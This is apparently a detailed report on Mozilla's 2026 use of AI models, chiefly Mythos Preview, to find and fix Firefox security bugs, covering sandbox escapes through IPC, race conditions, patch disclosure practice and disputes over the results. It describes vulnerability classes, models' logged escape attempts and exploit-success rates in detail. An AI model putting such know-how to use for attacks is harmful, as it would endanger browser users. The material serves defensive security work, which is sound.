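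IainIreland, the JavaScript engineer who considered these the most impressive bugs in the engine, pointed to one patch as an example. A reader replied that it wasn't obvious from the code why the old version was wrong or the new one right, and that the rule that made the difference seemed not to be written down. IainIreland said the patch's test had explanatory comments, but Mozilla had not yet published it because it could help attackers.

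The exchange suggests why such bugs can survive years of human review. Each piece of code may be correct by itself, but the reviewer has to know what could happen between two of them. IainIreland thought a model's findings resembled those of a human researcher reading the code. Bugs found by fuzzers, by contrast, often came from harmless-looking statements that happened to combine several unusual cases.

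Other people in the discussion disagreed about whether Rust would have helped. It would prevent some of these bugs, because its compiler normally rejects code that changes a table while something else holds a reference to one of its entries. But a Rust program can still check a value, then act on that check after another process or a website has changed the value.

### A number that looked like an address

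Of the four published sandbox escapes through IPC, bug 2022034 is the clearest example of how a tiny oversight can let an attacker get from the content process to the parent. Its test, like those for the other three, starts with a content process that the model altered to act as if an attacker controlled it.

Firefox's JavaScript engine stores each value in 64 bits. Under the standard format for floating-point numbers, about nine quadrillion bit patterns mean NaN, or "not a number", the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. The engine needs only one of these patterns for NaN, so it uses some of the others for different kinds of value, a technique called NaN-boxing. For an object, the top 17 bits contain a label that identifies it as an object, and the other 47 contain its address.

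The technique is safe only if every real NaN has the standard pattern. When the parent process received a floating-point number from a content process, it copied all 64 bits into a JavaScript value without checking for nonstandard NaNs. A compromised content process could send a NaN whose bits matched the label for an object. The parent would then treat the remaining bits, which the attacker could choose, as that object's address.

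In the test, the parent crashed when it tried to read the fake object. According to Mozilla's *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization*, a real attacker would also have to arrange the parent's memory or learn an address in it, and then get the parent's own JavaScript to use the object in the right way. The model labeled the flaw critical. Mozilla rated it sec-high, and an engineer reviewing the fix called the flaw "a great find". The fix replaces any NaN that arrives this way with the standard one, and the engine already had a function for that.

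The flaw came from a project to make these messages safer. In December 2025, *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages* (McCreight, 2025) announced new code for packing and unpacking JavaScript values sent to the parent, so that Firefox could check that each message contained the right types of data. The older code also behaved strangely when it failed to copy a value, according to Mozilla's *Typed serialization for JS actor messages*. McCreight (mccr8 online) knew about NaN-boxing but had concentrated on the more complicated parts of the new code. "It is just a floating point value, what could go wrong?" McCreight wrote afterwards.

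The old code had its own fuzzing target, a program that lets a fuzzer test one component directly. Mozilla added it in Firefox 97 because errors in that code could lead to sandbox escapes, as Mozilla's *Land fuzzing target for StructuredCloneData* explains. The new code was only a few months old when the model found the flaw, so fuzzers had little time to test it. Mozilla's ordinary test sent the new code a standard NaN, checked that a NaN came out, and passed.

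A fuzzer that writes JavaScript would probably have sent the standard NaN too. A fuzzer that changes the raw bits of messages could have found the bug, but only about one random 64-bit number in 131,072 has the 17 bits that identify an object. The fuzzer would also have had to put that number in the right place in the right kind of message.

### Races and misplaced trust in the parent process

Websites can store data on a user's computer in a database called IndexedDB. Its code in the parent process keeps a reference count for each object, which is the number of parts of the program using it, and Firefox frees the object when the count falls to zero. Bug 2021894 let a compromised content process exploit a race condition to interfere with these counts, so that the parent used an object it had already freed.

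A race can leave a reference count too low. Suppose the count is 2 and two threads start using the object at the same time. Each reads 2, adds one and writes 3, although the count should now be 4. After three of the four users have finished, the count reaches zero, and Firefox frees the object while the fourth is still using it. Programmers usually prevent this by making each change to the count indivisible, or by letting only one thread make changes.

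The bug depended on unrepeatable timing and a specific sequence of messages, both of which fuzzers handle badly. Mozilla describes the model's test case as reliable, which is hard to achieve for a race between processes. This meant the developers could use it to check their fix.

In bug 2022733, the model made a race condition easier to trigger. WebTransport lets a page open a fast two-way connection to a server, and the page can supply hashes (fingerprints) of the security certificates it will accept. The parent process copies the list of hashes, changing many reference counts as it does so. Copying a short list takes almost no time, so the test case sent thousands of hashes to keep the parent busy long enough for another message to interfere. A fuzzer might try a long list by chance, but the length alone causes no error, so no feedback would steer the fuzzer toward also sending another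 message at that moment.

Bug 2023817 let a compromised content process send the parent process any image as desktop wallpaper, which the parent would then decode. Image decoders are complicated and have often had security bugs, so browsers try to run them in a sandboxed process. An attacker who knew of a bug in one of Firefox's decoders could have used the wallpaper feature to trigger it in the parent. Bug 2023817 caused no memory error by itself, and Mozilla calls the decoder bug an attacker would need "hypothetical".

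Fuzzing would not have revealed the flaw, because the parent process would have decoded the picture correctly. Recognising the flaw requires asking who supplied the picture and whether the parent process should trust it, and Mozilla says this reasoning is difficult to automate. One way to fix such a flaw is to decode the picture in a sandboxed process and pass only the finished pixels to the parent.

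### The RLBox gap and the DNS leak

RLBox relies on Firefox to check whatever an isolated library returns. Firefox should copy each value into its own memory and then check the copy. If it checked the value in the library's memory, a compromised library could change the value after the check and before Firefox used it.

In bug 2029813, the model found a gap in the logic that checks values as Firefox copies them out of the library's memory region. An attacker who had already taken over the library by other means could use the gap to affect memory outside that region. The attacker would still be inside the content process, so this was an escape from RLBox and not from the main sandbox.

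Ordinary fuzzing of a font library would be unlikely to reveal this. The fuzzer supplies damaged fonts and looks for errors in the library, but the library's code is still written to return correct results. To test RLBox, the fuzzer has to take the library's place and return results designed to cause harm.

For bug 2023958, the model had to imitate a hostile server. Before Firefox connects to a website, it requests the site's address from a DNS server. It may also request a record with connection details, including a key for hiding the site's name from people watching the network. DNS answers normally arrive over a fast protocol called UDP. If an answer is too long, the computer repeats the request over a slower one, TCP. In an unusual case during this switch, Firefox read past the end of the answer and exposed other data from the parent process's memory.

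Such a leak can reveal memory addresses that a further exploit needs, but it does not give an attacker control of the parent process. A fuzzer that generates web pages never reaches this code in the right state, because the page does not control the DNS server's answers. The model intercepted Firefox's calls to the system's DNS functions and supplied false answers.

### Attacks that frozen prototypes stopped

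Mozilla also learned from attacks that failed. Much of the parent process's code is JavaScript, where objects inherit features from shared objects called prototypes. All ordinary arrays, for example, get their standard functions from one prototype. In an attack called prototype pollution, the attacker changes a prototype, and privileged code may then call the attacker's function instead of the standard one.

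In recent years, researchers had sent Mozilla several clever sandbox escapes that worked this way. Each depended on a particular mistake that let the researchers change a prototype in the parent. Mozilla decided to freeze the prototypes by default rather than fix those mistakes one by one, so that even code with a similar mistake cannot change a prototype.

Engineers found in the harness's logs that the models had tried many times to escape through prototypes and that the frozen prototypes had blocked them. Mozilla found this more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs. It does not say how many attempts there were, or how many would have succeeded without the change. But the logs are better evidence that the change worked than the absence of such bugs from the results, because the harness mainly detects crashes and a successful attack through a prototype might not have caused one.

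The NaN bug shows how a mistake can recur when developers fix only one instance of it. Mozilla's *Assertion failure* records that Christian Holler reported the same kind of error about 15 years earlier, in the JavaScript engine's code for packing and unpacking values. Engineers fixed it there, and the older code for messages between processes still handled NaNs correctly in 2026, but the new code did not. Holler, by then one of the people running Mozilla's AI search for bugs, also reported the new error.

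Besides the immediate fix, that report proposed that Firefox replace unusual NaNs in every floating-point number that one process sends another, whatever the receiving code does with it. McCreight had independently thought of the same change. He doubted that any part of Firefox needed the unusual patterns, but wanted to test this first. With this change, engineers writing code for these messages would not have to remember how the JavaScript engine stores objects.

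Developers can remove a class of bug this way only when they can forbid the dangerous operation without breaking much else. Firefox's privileged code rarely has a good reason to change a shared prototype, but C++ code has to free memory all the time, so the use-after-frees in this group needed separate repairs. A general defence can also have bugs, as RLBox did. But every library that Firefox isolates with RLBox depends on the same kind of check, so repairing that check helps protect against undiscovered flaws in those libraries.

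## How the bugs were fixed and shipped

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as a developer adds it, usually before users have the update. Mozilla therefore handles security fixes more secretively than ordinary ones.

### From private report to public advisory

Bug 2022034, in which the parent process could mistake a number for an address, began as a private report in Bugzilla. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* explains that outsiders can see only the ID number of such a bug, not its title, its comments or the names of the people involved. In spring 2026 Mozilla also kept private some bugs that it might normally have made public, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos. IainIreland, the JavaScript engineer, said these bugs did not count towards the 271.

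Engineers then rate the bug, in this case as sec-high. Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle* sets a goal of fixing sec-high bugs within six weeks. Outside researchers commonly publish their findings after 60 days, so a fix that took the full six weeks would leave 18 days for testing and release.

Mozilla has documented cases of outsiders watching Firefox's code for security patches. The developer who writes a security fix should test it on their own machine, because anyone can see what runs on Try, Mozilla's shared test servers. A developer who has to use Try can mix the fix with unrelated work in the same area or present it as a performance improvement, but must leave out the test case that triggers the bug. The finished change's description should not contain words such as "security" or "overflow", or name the person who approved the change, because that name alone could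 reveal what kind of fix it is.

Another developer reviews the patch. Some patches also need "sec-approval", in which Mozilla's security team decides when the fix may enter the public code. An older version of Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* gave the purpose as "don't 0-day ourselves". Most bugs rated sec-high, which include 180 of the 271, needed this approval.

The current *Security Bug Approval Process* requires approval for a fix only if the flaw is in the parent process and a content process can trigger it. The fix for bug 2022034 would need approval, but a developer could add the fix for the use-after-free in the object element without asking. Mozilla relaxed the requirement because people can often use AI tools to work out a flaw from its fix, so disguising a fix is less useful and releasing it quickly is more important. Firefox 149's source code still contained the older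 rules, so some of the spring's fixes probably went through the longer procedure.

A developer asking for approval explains how easily someone could deduce the flaw from the patch, which older versions have the flaw, how hard it would be to fix them too, and how likely the patch is to break something. The approvers most often answer "land whenever", which lets the developer add the patch at once. They can also hold the patch until closer to the release date, or ask the developer to leave the revealing parts for later.

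The patch first goes into the main development code. Release managers then decide whether to let it reach users with the next regular release or copy it into the beta version and older supported versions, which Mozilla calls uplifting. They discuss the riskier cases with the security team at a weekly meeting.

Mozilla publishes an advisory with the release, but usually keeps the bug report private for about six months. It opened bug 2022034 early, in May, as one of its twelve examples. Mozilla has since stopped grouping its own memory bugs under shared CVEs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that each of these bugs now gets a separate advisory, in anticipation of a possible change to the CVE rules.

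### The same fixes in several versions

Mozilla shipped fixes for the flaws Mythos Preview found in four Firefox releases. The first, 149.0.2, came out on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The grouped entry in Mozilla's advisory (Mozilla, 2026) credits three employees and the fuzzing team, and does not mention Mythos.

Each release had corresponding extended support releases. The versions below come from Mozilla's advisories and, for 150.0.1, from AhnLab's *Mozilla Product Security Update Advisory*.

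| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Matching extended support releases |
|---|---|---|
| 149.0.2 | 7 April | 115.34.1 and 140.9.1 |
| 150 | 21 April | 115.35 and 140.10 |
| 150.0.1 | Between 21 April and 7 May | 115.35.1 and 140.10.1 |
| 150.0.2 | 7 May | 115.35.2 and 140.10.2 |

Thunderbird, an email program that shares much of Firefox's code, needed many of the same fixes. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 also lists Thunderbird 150 and 140.10.

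Older versions add work because a patch written for today's code may not fit code from 2023. A developer then has to write a second version, called a backport, and someone has to test it. The three grouped CVEs in Firefox 150 give an idea of the scale. One group affected only the current version, one also affected release 140, and one affected release 115 as well. Counting each bug once for every version that needed the fix, Mozilla's published group sizes give:

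154 × 1 + 107 × 2 + 55 × 3 = 533

Mozilla probably swapped the 154 and the 55, in which case the total is 731. Many patches will have worked in all the versions unchanged, but Mozilla still had to apply well over 500 fixes for the 316 bugs, not counting Thunderbird.

### More than a hundred contributors

Mozilla says that over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Others built the pipeline, triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed their release. Mozilla shipped 560 security fixes in Firefox from February to April, an average of fewer than six per code contributor. But most of the fixes came in one month, each needed a reviewer, and many of the developers presumably had other work planned. Mozilla acknowledged "long days", and Holley wrote in its April announcement that the team had been working around the clock since February. He warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize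 everything else".

Mozilla handled the surge in fixes without hiring more people. *More Mythos and Mozilla* quotes Stephanie Domas, Mozilla's vice-president for security, who compared 31 fixes a year earlier with 423 in April 2026 and added, "Same team. Same codebase." The time had to come from other work, and Mozilla has not listed the features or repairs it postponed.

The extra work continued after the spring. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reported in November that security fixes took up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. That left 73% for other work, down from about 90%, a cut of almost a fifth if the team stayed the same size. The article attributes its account to unnamed foreign media, so its figures are less certain than those Mozilla published.

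### Who wrote the fixes

Holley's announcement describes using AI models to "find and fix" vulnerabilities, but it does not say that AI wrote many of the fixes in Firefox 150. Velasco made that claim in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article based on the announcement. Some readers came away thinking that AI had repaired Firefox as well as searched it, an impression the announcement's wording could easily give.

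AI proposed a fix for each confirmed bug. The harness applies the patch, rebuilds Firefox and opens the original test case again. Vo reports that Grinstead cautioned that if the crash disappears, the patch has dealt with that particular failure, but a similar one may remain.

The 20-year-old XSLT bug shows how a bad patch could pass its test. Firefox crashed when one key() call filled a table that another call was still using. If an agent only made the table larger, the test page would no longer fill it and the crash would disappear, but an attacker could cause it again by adding more entries. The standard fix, which looks up the entry again, would stop both crashes.

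Every candidate patch therefore goes through Mozilla's ordinary review. sfink, who works on the JavaScript engine, did not find much value in the AI-written patches that came with bug reports. Some helped illustrate the problem and some were a decent place to start, but sfink still had to work out the right fix independently, and it matched the AI's in only a "handful" of cases. This is one developer's experience in an unusually difficult part of the browser. Even there, the models sometimes suggested the correct fix, as the engineer responsible for the WebAssembly compiler mistake confirmed in that case.

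Mozilla's count of contributors does not show how much of the final code came from a model, because any of the hundred could have submitted a patch that a model had largely written. The *Firefox AI Coding Policy* allows developers to use AI tools if the result meets the same standards as any other patch, and says that "responsibility always stays with the human behind the change". The evidence suggests that AI drafted many candidate fixes, and that people decided what to ship and wrote or rewrote much of it. Mozilla has not published a share for either, so there is no figure for Velasco's "many".

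Other companies describe a larger role for AI. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome uses the company's Gemini model to automate finding, triaging and patching vulnerabilities. AI bug reports also now normally include suggested fixes. OpenAI included proposed fixes when it sent Mozilla 81 Firefox vulnerabilities found by its GPT-6 Cyber model, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

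### The easy fix and the right fix

Reviewers also have to decide how much a fix should cover. A developer can add a missing check only where the test case caused a crash, or change the underlying design so that the mistake cannot happen anywhere. In his 2016 essay, Holley called these the easy fix and the right fix. The easy fix ships sooner but gives less confidence that the problem is gone. He wrote that a team that insists on the right fix every time will never ship anything.

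Holley argued that security changes this trade-off because an easy fix can do more harm than good. Attackers study the fixes, and once Mozilla repairs one unsafe piece of code, they can search the rest of Firefox for the same pattern. They need to find only one place that Mozilla missed.

His example was the "confused deputy" project of 2013 and 2014. The mistakes were so subtle that Mozilla could not expect everyone writing JavaScript for Firefox to avoid them, and it had no control over people who wrote add-ons. Handing each bug to the developer who had written the code, "along with a scolding for doing things wrong", would therefore not have been enough. Mozilla also could not forbid the risky operations, because a lot of existing code depended on them. Engineers spent a year making those operations safe while keeping them working. By the time Mozilla learned that an intruder had read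 confidential bug reports, all but two of the high-severity bugs in them had been fixed in the released version. Holley thought that even the attack code in those reports would probably have been useless, because the project had also removed similar flaws nearby.

Mozilla had 423 bugs to fix in a month, so it could not spend a year on each. But larger changes can be very valuable, as the frozen prototypes show, and Mozilla could still look beyond the line that crashed. Grinstead told Vo about a case where the agent proposed a correct fix for a missing check. An experienced engineer noticed the same problem in several related places and turned the patch into a broader design change. IainIreland's colleagues also searched by hand for bugs similar to one they had fixed, using Opus as an additional check. For bug 2022034, Mozilla repaired the faulty code first and separately considered a general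 rule for numbers sent between processes. That order makes sense when a small patch can protect users now and the larger change needs testing.

AI strengthens Holley's case against stopping at the easy fix, since a model can search for a known pattern far faster than a person can. Mozilla's rules now warn developers that AI is very good at finding new bugs from a description of a pattern. If a design problem may take more than six months to solve, the rules tell developers to open a second report for it instead of discussing it in a bug report filed by an outsider. The second report should be tagged "sec-audit" for a search for similar mistakes or "sec-want" for a design change.

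### The risk of breaking something else

A broader fix changes more code, so more can go wrong. Changes meant to improve Firefox introduced two of the twelve published bugs, the WebAssembly flaw and bug 2022034.

Mozilla's May account does not mention any fix that Mozilla had to withdraw or that broke another part of the browser. With more than 400 changes in a month, a few probably caused problems, and the quality of the patches would be easier to judge if Mozilla published the number. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a broader concern in November, warning that the many flaws found by AI could lead to more system failures and outages if companies handled them badly, according to 何.

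Mozilla's approvers can ask for a risky patch to spend time in Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox, before it goes into a release. This gives volunteers time to find problems, but it also gives anyone reading the public code more time to work out which flaw the patch fixes.

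## April and May 2026: the dispute over what the result proves

Holley's April post reported a large number of bugs but gave readers very little evidence to check that number. The ratings and twelve bug reports that Mozilla published in May changed some readers' minds. One Hacker News reader who had dismissed the April post as "shameless product boosterism" for Anthropic now found it hard to deny that the post had some substance. Others still disputed whether the 271 bugs were dangerous and how much credit Mythos deserved.

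### Ordinary bugs or security bugs

A review on the website xark.es examined the code changes in Firefox 150 and argued that many of the 271 flaws were ordinary bugs. A Hacker News commenter similarly objected to the word "vulnerability", arguing that a flaw is only a bug until someone proves that it affects security. The commenter thought finding 271 valid bugs was impressive enough.

Reviewers can read the commits that fixed the bugs, but the bug reports are not public. A routine-looking fix doesn't prove that a bug was harmless, because Mozilla disguises its security fixes and the changed lines can look trivial even when the flaw was serious, as with the single comparison in the WebAssembly compiler. The commits also don't show whether Mythos, another model or a fuzzer found a bug, so a reviewer cannot separate the 271 from the 45 others that shared their CVEs.

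IainIreland, the JavaScript engineer, conceded that the 271 were "absolutely not" all exploitable, but said they were all security bugs by the standards Mozilla had applied for years. If Mozilla was overcounting real vulnerabilities, it had overcounted them in the same way in earlier figures, so the jump in April was real.

This is a good defence of the comparison with 2025, but it doesn't show how much danger Mozilla removed. Even the comparison works only if the mix of bugs stayed roughly the same. If the memory errors Mythos found were harder to exploit, on average, than those Mozilla fixed in 2025, April's figures would exaggerate the improvement in users' safety. Mozilla has published nothing that would settle whether they were harder to exploit.

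Another commenter thought 271 was unremarkable, because a new compiler with stricter warnings can easily turn up 200 bugs in a project the size of Firefox. Sfink, who also works on the JavaScript engine, replied that most new compiler warnings are false alarms, so they are better compared with the thousands of raw findings that the models produced before any checks. Someone else recalled that Coverity, a commercial source-code scanner, had raised a "colossal" number of false positives about Firefox more than ten years earlier, because it flagged patterns that were safe as Mozilla used them.

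### Whether the bugs had test cases

The xark.es review also assumed there were no test cases. Firefox's public code gives that impression because Mozilla holds back the tests for security bugs. But mozdeco, the Mozilla engineer, had said that "easily more than 90%" of the bugs had one. If that holds for the 271, at most 27 lacked a test case. The real number is probably lower, because the exceptions came from people reading code, not from the pipeline.

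Mozilla's advisory had added to the doubts. It states that "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption", and one reader concluded that most of them showed none. Mozdeco answered that Mozilla had used this sentence for years and that almost all of the bugs Mythos found did show such evidence. Sfink suggested that the wording was also cautious because reading past the end of a block of memory is dangerous but does not corrupt the memory, since it does not change it.

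In May, outsiders had to take most of this on trust because about 260 of the 271 reports were still private. But once Mozilla opened them, anyone would be able to check whether the test cases existed, so an engineer would have little reason to lie about them.

### What "almost no false positives" means

Dan Goodin reported for Ars Technica that Mozilla also claimed "almost no false positives". The claim covers the reports that reached engineers after the harness had tested them. Engineers counted fewer than 15 false positives, which would be about one report in twenty if they all came from the same batch as the 271. As far as Sfink knew, Mozilla had not judged any of the 271 themselves to be false.

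The claim is therefore about the whole system, not about Mythos alone, and it gives no indication of how many bugs the system missed.

A true positive may not matter for security. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 of the reports Anthropic sent Mozilla from the Opus 4.6 scan were true positives, because AddressSanitizer "perfectly" separates real bugs from imaginary ones. Mozilla judged only 22 of them to be vulnerabilities, so if Anthropic had presented all 112 as vulnerabilities, 80% would have been false positives. This is less of a problem for the 271, because Mozilla had given each one a security rating before announcing the total.

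### Why Mozilla did not test the bugs with exploits

A reader of Schneier's post asked how many of the bugs anyone other than a few governments could exploit. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that Mythos was supposed to be good at writing exploits, so Mozilla could have tried to find out by asking it to write one for each bug.

Mozdeco replied that Mozilla would "of course" rather scan more code than write exploits. Mozilla gave the same reason in its May account. It is a good reason for a browser maker, which has to fix a bug with or without an exploit, but it doesn't answer the reader's question. The best available evidence on that question comes from Anthropic's tests on an older version of Firefox.

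### What Mythos could exploit

Mythos Preview's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes a standard test that Anthropic developed from its March exploit experiment with Opus 4.6. The model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. It made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all.

As in March, the model attacked the JavaScript engine running without the browser's sandbox. It earned full marks for reading and copying a secret, and half marks for causing a crash it could partly control.

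Mythos's 181 full successes came to 72.4% of its attempts. Anthropic then repeated the test without the two bugs that Mythos had used in nearly all its successes. *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's chapter on hacking, gives the results from its charts:

| Attempts with full or partial control | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes supplied | 84.0% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
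| Two most useful bugs left out | 85.2% | 7.6% | 12.0% |

Without those two bugs, Mythos still gained at least partial control about as often, but its rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. A reader of Schneier's post said that without the two bugs, the results were "pretty much pure marketing hype."

The reader had a point. The 181 successes show that Mythos could very reliably exploit two bugs well suited to exploitation, and many people probably took the number to mean something broader. Across both versions of the test, Mythos used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

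But an attacker may need only one good bug at this stage. Mythos kept picking the same two bugs whichever crash it started from, so it could identify which flaws were worth pursuing. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 also identified these two but could not exploit them. That would explain why it did better when they were missing and it had to explore the others.

The test's result of four bugs in 50 categories does not show that about 8% of the 271 flaws are exploitable. The crashes in the test came from the JavaScript engine, and many were probably harmless. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 148 lists only nine of Anthropic's vulnerabilities in that part of the browser. Each attempt was also limited, so a failed attempt does not show that a bug is safe. The test did not cover sandbox escapes, which accounted for several of the most serious findings in Firefox 150.

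Other results on what Mythos could do against a complete system are mixed. Carlini and colleagues report that it combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but they do not name the browser. In a test by an outside group, also described in the system card, Mythos found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

In June, Anthropic published results for flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that had become public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos turned such flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. A model like this can therefore exploit some Firefox bugs quickly, but no one has published what share of the 271 it could exploit that quickly.

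### Why 22 against 271 is not a fair test

The jump from 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 to 271 in Firefox 150 does not measure the new model alone, because much else had changed:

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Duration | About two weeks | Not published |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Not published |
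| Security bugs found | 22 | 271 |

Mythos benefited from Mozilla's own harness, which engineers had already tuned with Opus 4.6. But Opus had searched the same code first, so Mozilla had already fixed some of the easier bugs before Mythos searched it.

To compare the two models fairly, Mozilla would have to run both in the same harness, on the same files and with the same budget, using a copy of Firefox from before either search. It has not published such a test, or a count of the bugs that Opus 4.6 found in its harness. The April figures are a little more helpful, since Mozilla released about 308 fixes that month for bugs found by Mythos and about 37 for bugs that other models had found in the pipeline. But it did not report how long it ran each model, and it may have used Mythos far more.

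Anthropic has compared the models under equal conditions on other software. In its test on a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe grades, and Mythos caused 595. Of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, Opus reproduced 67% and Mythos 83%.

These gaps are much smaller than the one between 22 and 271. They suggest that the model roughly doubled how many bugs a search could find, and that the harness, the engineers and the length of the search account for much of the remaining increase. The model's share could be larger in Firefox, because years of fuzzing had removed the easy bugs and left those where a slightly better model makes the most difference. Grinstead's judgement that the model and the harness deserve about equal credit fits this evidence reasonably well.

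The models differed far more at exploiting bugs than at finding them. A similar gap appeared between later models. Anthropic reported in a system card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on the same Firefox 147 test.

### How Firefox engineers saw the difference

The engineers who received the reports thought Mythos had made a large difference. When asked whether Opus could have found the same bugs with the right prompts, IainIreland replied that perhaps it could, "but if so, where are they?" IainIreland reasoned that people had surely asked earlier models to find bugs in Firefox, yet among the security bugs IainIreland had recently fixed, all those that involved AI seemed to come from Mythos.

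IainIreland compared this to uranium, where one lump may reach critical mass and start a chain reaction while a slightly smaller one does not. Mythos might likewise be only a little better than Opus at several steps, but that could be enough to make a simple prompt productive. Someone might get similar results from Opus with a clever enough system, but having to devise one is itself a barrier.

Sfink remembered the scans arriving in waves. Opus first brought a rush of bugs in the JavaScript engine, which then mostly died down. Other teams had a harder time and never quite recovered from one wave before the next arrived. Mythos brought a larger wave of better bugs, and in May sfink did not think it had ended. Sfink also suspected that Mythos needed much less help from a harness.

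Another participant asked whether the difference came from effort, since nobody had run such a focused search before Mozilla and Anthropic did. Sfink called this a fair point and admitted to "kind of comparing apples and oranges". Outside researchers, presumably using Opus 4.6, had sent in only a small, steady number of bugs, but they did not have Mozilla's tools or staff. Those reports had since mostly stopped. Sfink suggested several possible reasons, including new restrictions on publicly available models and the number of bugs Mozilla had already fixed.

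These accounts are useful because the engineers compared real reports from both models. But IainIreland had not used Mythos directly, and sfink saw only some of the incoming bugs. Neither could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the improvements Mozilla made to its harness over the same weeks.

### Small models and AISLE's experiment

AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding bugs, argued that Anthropic was giving Mythos too much credit. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that AISLE gave small, cheap models that anyone can download the code containing vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and that they produced much of the same analysis. Fort concludes that a company's advantage lies in the system built around a model, with security expertise designed into it.

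According to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, all eight models AISLE tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Another small model worked out the main steps of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security.

AISLE had made the task much easier by choosing the code beforehand. The essay *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that the models also received hints, and that AISLE did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when given a large program to search. Firefox has tens of millions of lines of code, so working out where to look is a large part of finding its flaws.

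The small models also raised many false alarms. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models recognised the real flaw in 18 of 18 tests but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 tests where there was none. At those rates, if one piece of code in a hundred contained a real flaw, a model scanning them all would report that flaw and 66 false ones. Mozilla's early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had failed for much the same reason.

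A harness could discard the 66 false alarms by requiring test cases, but the small model would then have to write a working test for the real flaw, which AISLE's experiment did not show it could do. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers AISLE's work and another attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings. Neither attempt ruled out that Mythos was better at building usable exploits.

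Fort expected cheap models to make up for some of their weakness by searching more code. The Decoder quotes his comparison of "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere with one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Searching more code may work for bugs that a small model can recognise in a single file. The argument is less convincing for the NaN flaw in Firefox, where a model had to connect the messages between processes with how the JavaScript engine stores numbers. Searching more files will not help if none of the cheap models can make that connection.

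In a reply to the essay, quoted in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from the record of AISLE's full system. He wrote that the full system had found unknown flaws in well-tested programs such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, and that its results matched and sometimes surpassed those of Mythos. That record is better evidence for his argument than the experiment with small models, because it shows that a good system can find serious bugs without Mythos. But AISLE ran neither its system nor the small models on the code that Mozilla searched, so the record does not show how many of the 271 flaws they would have found.

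Schneier accepted both sides of the dispute. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* names him among the security experts who cited AISLE's study, and he also called 271 "an extraordinary number". These views are compatible because AI can be very good at finding bugs even if other models can do it too. He agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix bugs and get updates to users quickly.

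### Bugs that a person could have found

Holley had written, as reassurance, that an elite human researcher could have found all of the bugs. If the model had found kinds of flaws that nobody could understand, engineers would have had no way to know what else was hidden in their code. SecurityWeek put the remark directly under its headline, where it reads like an admission that Mythos had done nothing special.

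McCreight, who wrote the code containing the NaN flaw, similarly thought that a human researcher could have found the bug, but that Mythos had combined different areas of security nicely.

The remark is hard to test, because almost any bug looks findable once someone has explained it. It also describes what a person could do with unlimited time. Skilled people had searched for years without finding the 20-year-old XSLT bug. The result is stronger evidence that Mythos could do a lot of expert work quickly than that it could do something experts cannot.

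Another reader of Schneier's post took the number of bugs as a sign of bad code and shallow review, and wondered whether an ordinary audit would have found as many. Shallow review is an unlikely explanation, given Firefox's long record of fuzzing, bounties and contests. The question about an audit is harder to dismiss, because Mozilla did not pay human experts to search the same code for comparison.

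### What the search cost

Mozilla has not published what it spent on the search, how much computing it used or how many hours its staff worked. Anthropic had promised usage credits to the organisations in Project Glasswing, and people on Hacker News assumed that Mozilla was getting the model free or at a discount. If so, Mozilla's bill would understate the full cost of the search.

Anthropic has given costs for other programs. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video software, cost roughly $10,000. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

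At $20 a run, a single run on each of 6,000 files would cost $120,000, or about $440 for each of the 271 bugs. This is only a rough guess, and the true cost could easily be several times higher. Mozilla searched some files repeatedly and may have searched more than 6,000. Its agents also had to run the browser for each test, and a second model checked the results.

Even then, the search might have been cheap compared with paying outsiders. Under the bounty rules of November 2026, Mozilla pays up to $3,000 for most high-severity bugs, so 180 of them could cost it $540,000, and more if some were sandbox escapes. But years of bounties had not brought in these bugs, so Mozilla could not simply have bought them that way.

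The fixes may have cost more than the search. If triage, repair, review and testing took two working days per bug, all 271 would have taken one person 542 working days, or roughly two and a half years. This estimate excludes the time Mozilla spent building the pipeline.

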